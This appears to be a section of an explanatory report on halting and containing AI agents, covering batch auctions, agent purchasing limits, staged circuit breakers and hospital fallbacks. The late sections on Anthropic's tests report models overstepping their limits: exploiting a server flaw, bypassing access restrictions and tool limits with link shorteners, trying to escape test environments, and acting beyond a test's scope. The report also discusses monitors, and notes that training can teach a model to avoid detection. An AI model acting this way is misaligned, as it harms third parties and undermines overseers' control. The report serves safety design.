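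Exchanges could also match orders in timed batches, which would make speed less valuable. Most exchanges match orders continuously, ranking them by price and then by arrival time. In a frequent batch auction, which the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and treats them as if they had arrived together.

Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $100 when news makes them worth $100.10. A fast agent needs 3 milliseconds to react and the dealer needs 5. In a continuous market, the agent buys at $100 before the dealer can withdraw the offer. If the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the agent can beat the dealer only when the news arrives between 3 and 5 milliseconds before an auction, which happens 2% of the time. Even then, several fast agents may bid against each other and push the price up. Dealers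 therefore lose less to faster traders and can afford to offer more shares.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that such rules matter more as AI agents learn which behaviour a market rewards. If racing, delaying or withdrawing orders is profitable, agents may learn to do it even if each one works as its owner intended. Inverso and colleagues acknowledge that batches probably make price discovery less continuous. Their paper includes no experiment with AI agents, but batch trading has a long history. Taiwan's stock exchange used it during the trading day until March 2020.

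Batch auctions every tenth of a second would have done little in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, because the agents sold over one to four minutes and the auctions would not have given buyers noticeably more time. Faster agents made that crash worse, so reducing the reward for speed would help. But a language model that takes seconds or minutes to decide gains nothing from being a few milliseconds faster, so the auctions would have to be much further apart to change how people build such agents.

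### Agents that buy and pay

Some agents can now pay for goods as well as recommend them. Mastercard launched a service for this in Australia in January 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government.

They also describe how a purchase between companies could go wrong. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000. It corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The company then has to rely on the marketplace's process for settling disputes.

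Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits to a purchase, and that the marketplace allow a clearance period when the buyer can still intervene. A clearance period is more useful than a halt, which would stop the agent's next purchase without undoing the last one. Much of the burden falls on sellers, who have to wait before shipping or risk a cancellation. A one-day clearance period would hardly matter for servers that take a week to arrive, but it would make an agent useless for ordering dinner.

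A different danger arises when many agents make the same sensible decision. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the extra demand, and the agents all move to the next seller. Reid and colleagues propose slowing this down with a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

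How well the delay works depends on its design. Suppose each of three energy suppliers has 100,000 customers and can serve up to 150,000. Agents manage the contracts of 80% of all customers, and one supplier cuts its price.

| Rule | New customers | Supplier's total |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 160,000 within an hour | 260,000 |
| Every switch takes effect one day later | 160,000 a day later | 260,000 |
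| Each switch takes effect at a random time within ten days | 16,000 a day | 148,000 after three days |

In the last row, the supplier can close the offer after three days and cancel the remaining switches before it runs out of capacity. A fixed delay would help just as much if the supplier could see the waiting orders and refuse some of them, but otherwise the delay would only postpone the shortage.

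A company that owns a few shopping agents cannot tell whether thousands of others are about to make the same move. Reid and colleagues therefore also propose a system that monitors the whole population of agents and, if too many act alike, pauses them or limits how fast they transact. A marketplace could write this into its rules, but nobody has the authority to do it across the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator could halt a cascade running through several platforms, and that no standards body has organized the operators to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

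Both the delays and the monitoring remain proposals. A company can, on its own, cap how often its agents act, how much they spend and how often they use outside tools. But caps on single agents do little if one person can create many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each. At that ratio, a limit of ten purchases an hour per agent would let one person make nearly 900 an hour. The limit has to apply to the owner, so the marketplace needs a reliable way to identify each agent's owner.

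### A marketplace built to be halted

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a marketplace for AI agents with circuit breakers built in. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that many specialised agents working together could become far more capable than any one of them, and that people might not notice at first. They would keep the agents in a controlled economy, with monitored connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. A halt would work roughly as follows:

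1. Monitors watch for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools.
2. The system first responds locally, by raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market.
3. The most severe response is to pause all non-essential agent activity.
4. Full operation resumes after somebody has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

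The tiers let the operator match the response to the strength of the evidence. A brief rate limit on a few agents causes little disruption, so the operator can set a low threshold for it and accept frequent false alarms. A pause for everyone needs a much higher threshold.

Stopping an agent may also leave the tasks it delegated running. If it has passed tasks to five other agents, and each of those to five more, 30 agents are still working. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require the system to track everything an agent has delegated. They would also require a procedure for safely resuming the work after a false alarm.

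The full design is untested, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes for narrow uses. Nobody has long records of normal behaviour in such a marketplace, so the first thresholds would be guesses. The design also faces what they call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but a failure can spread through any connection that lets them do so.

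### Hospitals and control rooms

In a hospital or a grid control room, stopping the AI can do as much harm as leaving it running. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitors that can halt an agent or call in a person, and argues that they are most needed when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse, and the agent can choose freely among many tools. These criteria cover the harm an agent could do by acting, but a hospital also has to estimate the harm from stopping it.

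That is a reason to stop as little of the system as possible. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 treatment recommendations a month, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100. If every flag shut the system down for an hour, staff would work without it for about 109 hours a month, or about 15% of the time. If each flag instead held back only the flagged recommendation for a five-minute check by a doctor, the checks would take about nine hours of doctors' time a month.

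Narrow stops are not enough when the whole system is faulty, for instance after a bad update. The safe halted state then depends on what the AI was doing. If it only gave advice, the hospital can switch the advice off and let doctors use their own judgement. If it was adjusting a drug pump, a halt should probably leave the pump at the last dose a doctor approved and alert a nurse.

Operators in a grid control room can manage for a while without an AI system that suggests which lines to switch, because relays and load shedding don't depend on it. If the system also plans the output of power stations, the operators need a backup plan for the next few hours.

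Staff also have to know that the system has stopped. About two hours before the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour, and took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. An AI system that stops should therefore set off an alarm that doesn't depend on the AI.

A second AI model is a poor fallback if it comes from the same company. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers. An organisation that relied on one and kept the other as a backup would have lost access to both that day.

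Breeden raises similar questions about cyberattacks on banks. One option is to require important firms to have completely separate backup systems. Another is to let one bank take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022. Hospitals could make similar arrangements, but only if the hospital that takes over doesn't depend on the same AI service.

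### Anthropic disconnects its tests

Anthropic has used separation on its own models. In October 2026 it cut off live internet access for its internal tests of them, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects.

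Anthropic had limited the fetching tool, but shortened addresses from an ordinary web service offered a way around the limits, which shows how hard it is to control every route one at a time. Cutting the internet connection closes that route and others nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require a monitor to recognise a bad action in time. Most tests can also be halted safely because they can wait. However, Anthropic then learns less about how its models behave on the live internet.

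Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had already paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests that summer, after more serious incidents. In three cases, its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

Anthropic restarted its own tests with a new monitor. When the monitor detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators had to agree to use sealed environments with no internet access by default, and to check that they were sealed before every evaluation. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since restarted most of its training but kept some environments off until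 someone could review them.

The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar change and no longer allows internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The change followed a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

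These cases show that an organisation can cut a link quickly when it controls the tests and can tolerate a delay. They are much weaker evidence about agents in everyday use. The October cut applied to evaluations, although Anthropic had also found unintended actions in its ordinary internal use of Claude. Customers' agents often need the internet to do their work, so cutting their access would remove much of what customers pay for.

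### Objections and replies

A limit on one AI provider may send people to another. Someone whose agent has stopped could switch to a competitor or run a freely available model. Breeden says such models may be only four to eight months behind the best ones. Safety checks can also make agents slower and more expensive, so Tomašev and colleagues expect unsafe agents to have a competitive advantage unless the market rewards certified ones.

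One option is to put the limit at a point that all the activity has to pass through, such as an exchange or a payment network. In Mastercard's Australian service, the shop and the banks involved can tell that an AI agent made the purchase, so they could apply a limit whichever company's model the agent used.

A control can also shrink most cascades without covering everything, even if it leaks. Suppose each failure in the branching model causes an average of 1.5 more. A control that prevents just over a third of these further failures brings λ below 1. If half of the activity it blocks shifts to another route and does the same damage there, the control has to cover more than two thirds to bring λ below 1.

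Many harms from AI would produce no sudden signal, like a fall in price, that could trigger a halt. Suppose a system helps emergency doctors recognise heart attacks, and a hospital normally misses ten cases a year. An update that doubles the number adds less than one missed case a month, too few for the hospital to notice quickly. An automatic halt would not help here, but gradual release might. If 50 such hospitals received the update and another 50 kept the old version, the first group would miss about 83 cases in a month and the second about 42. The hospitals would have to pool their records to see the difference, and they may take a while to discover that a patient they sent home had a heart attack. Other harms, such as unwanted purchases, depend on volume, and a cap on spending limits these without needing a warning sign.

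Agents may also learn where a threshold is and act just before they reach it, as investors probably did in China in 2016. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the details of the monitoring secret from the agents. Secrecy probably matters less than keeping halts short, because the brief interruptions on European exchanges caused no rush even when traders knew the trigger. Agents that set off many halts could also work out a secret rule. Some thresholds are harmless to anticipate, such as a $100 spending cap, because an agent that spends $99 has stayed within the limit as its owner wanted.

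Training poses a harder problem, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid detection without changing the underlying behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid encouraging this.

The more people depend on an AI system, the more disruption a halt causes and the longer they will hesitate to order one. Exemptions for essential uses, such as those in the DeepMind proposal, would reduce the disruption but would give every owner a reason to call its agents essential. Essential uses can also be left without an exemption, as happened with the gas facilities in Texas.

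Regular practice would make halts less disruptive. Suppose a hospital ward has 90 shifts a month and its AI system saves a tenth of the staff's time. Working one shift a month without the system would lose about 0.1% of the month's staff time, but it would keep the staff's skills fresh and show which fallbacks are missing. If even a planned stop on a quiet day would put patients at risk, the ward has no safe halted state, and the hospital should create one before giving the system more to do.
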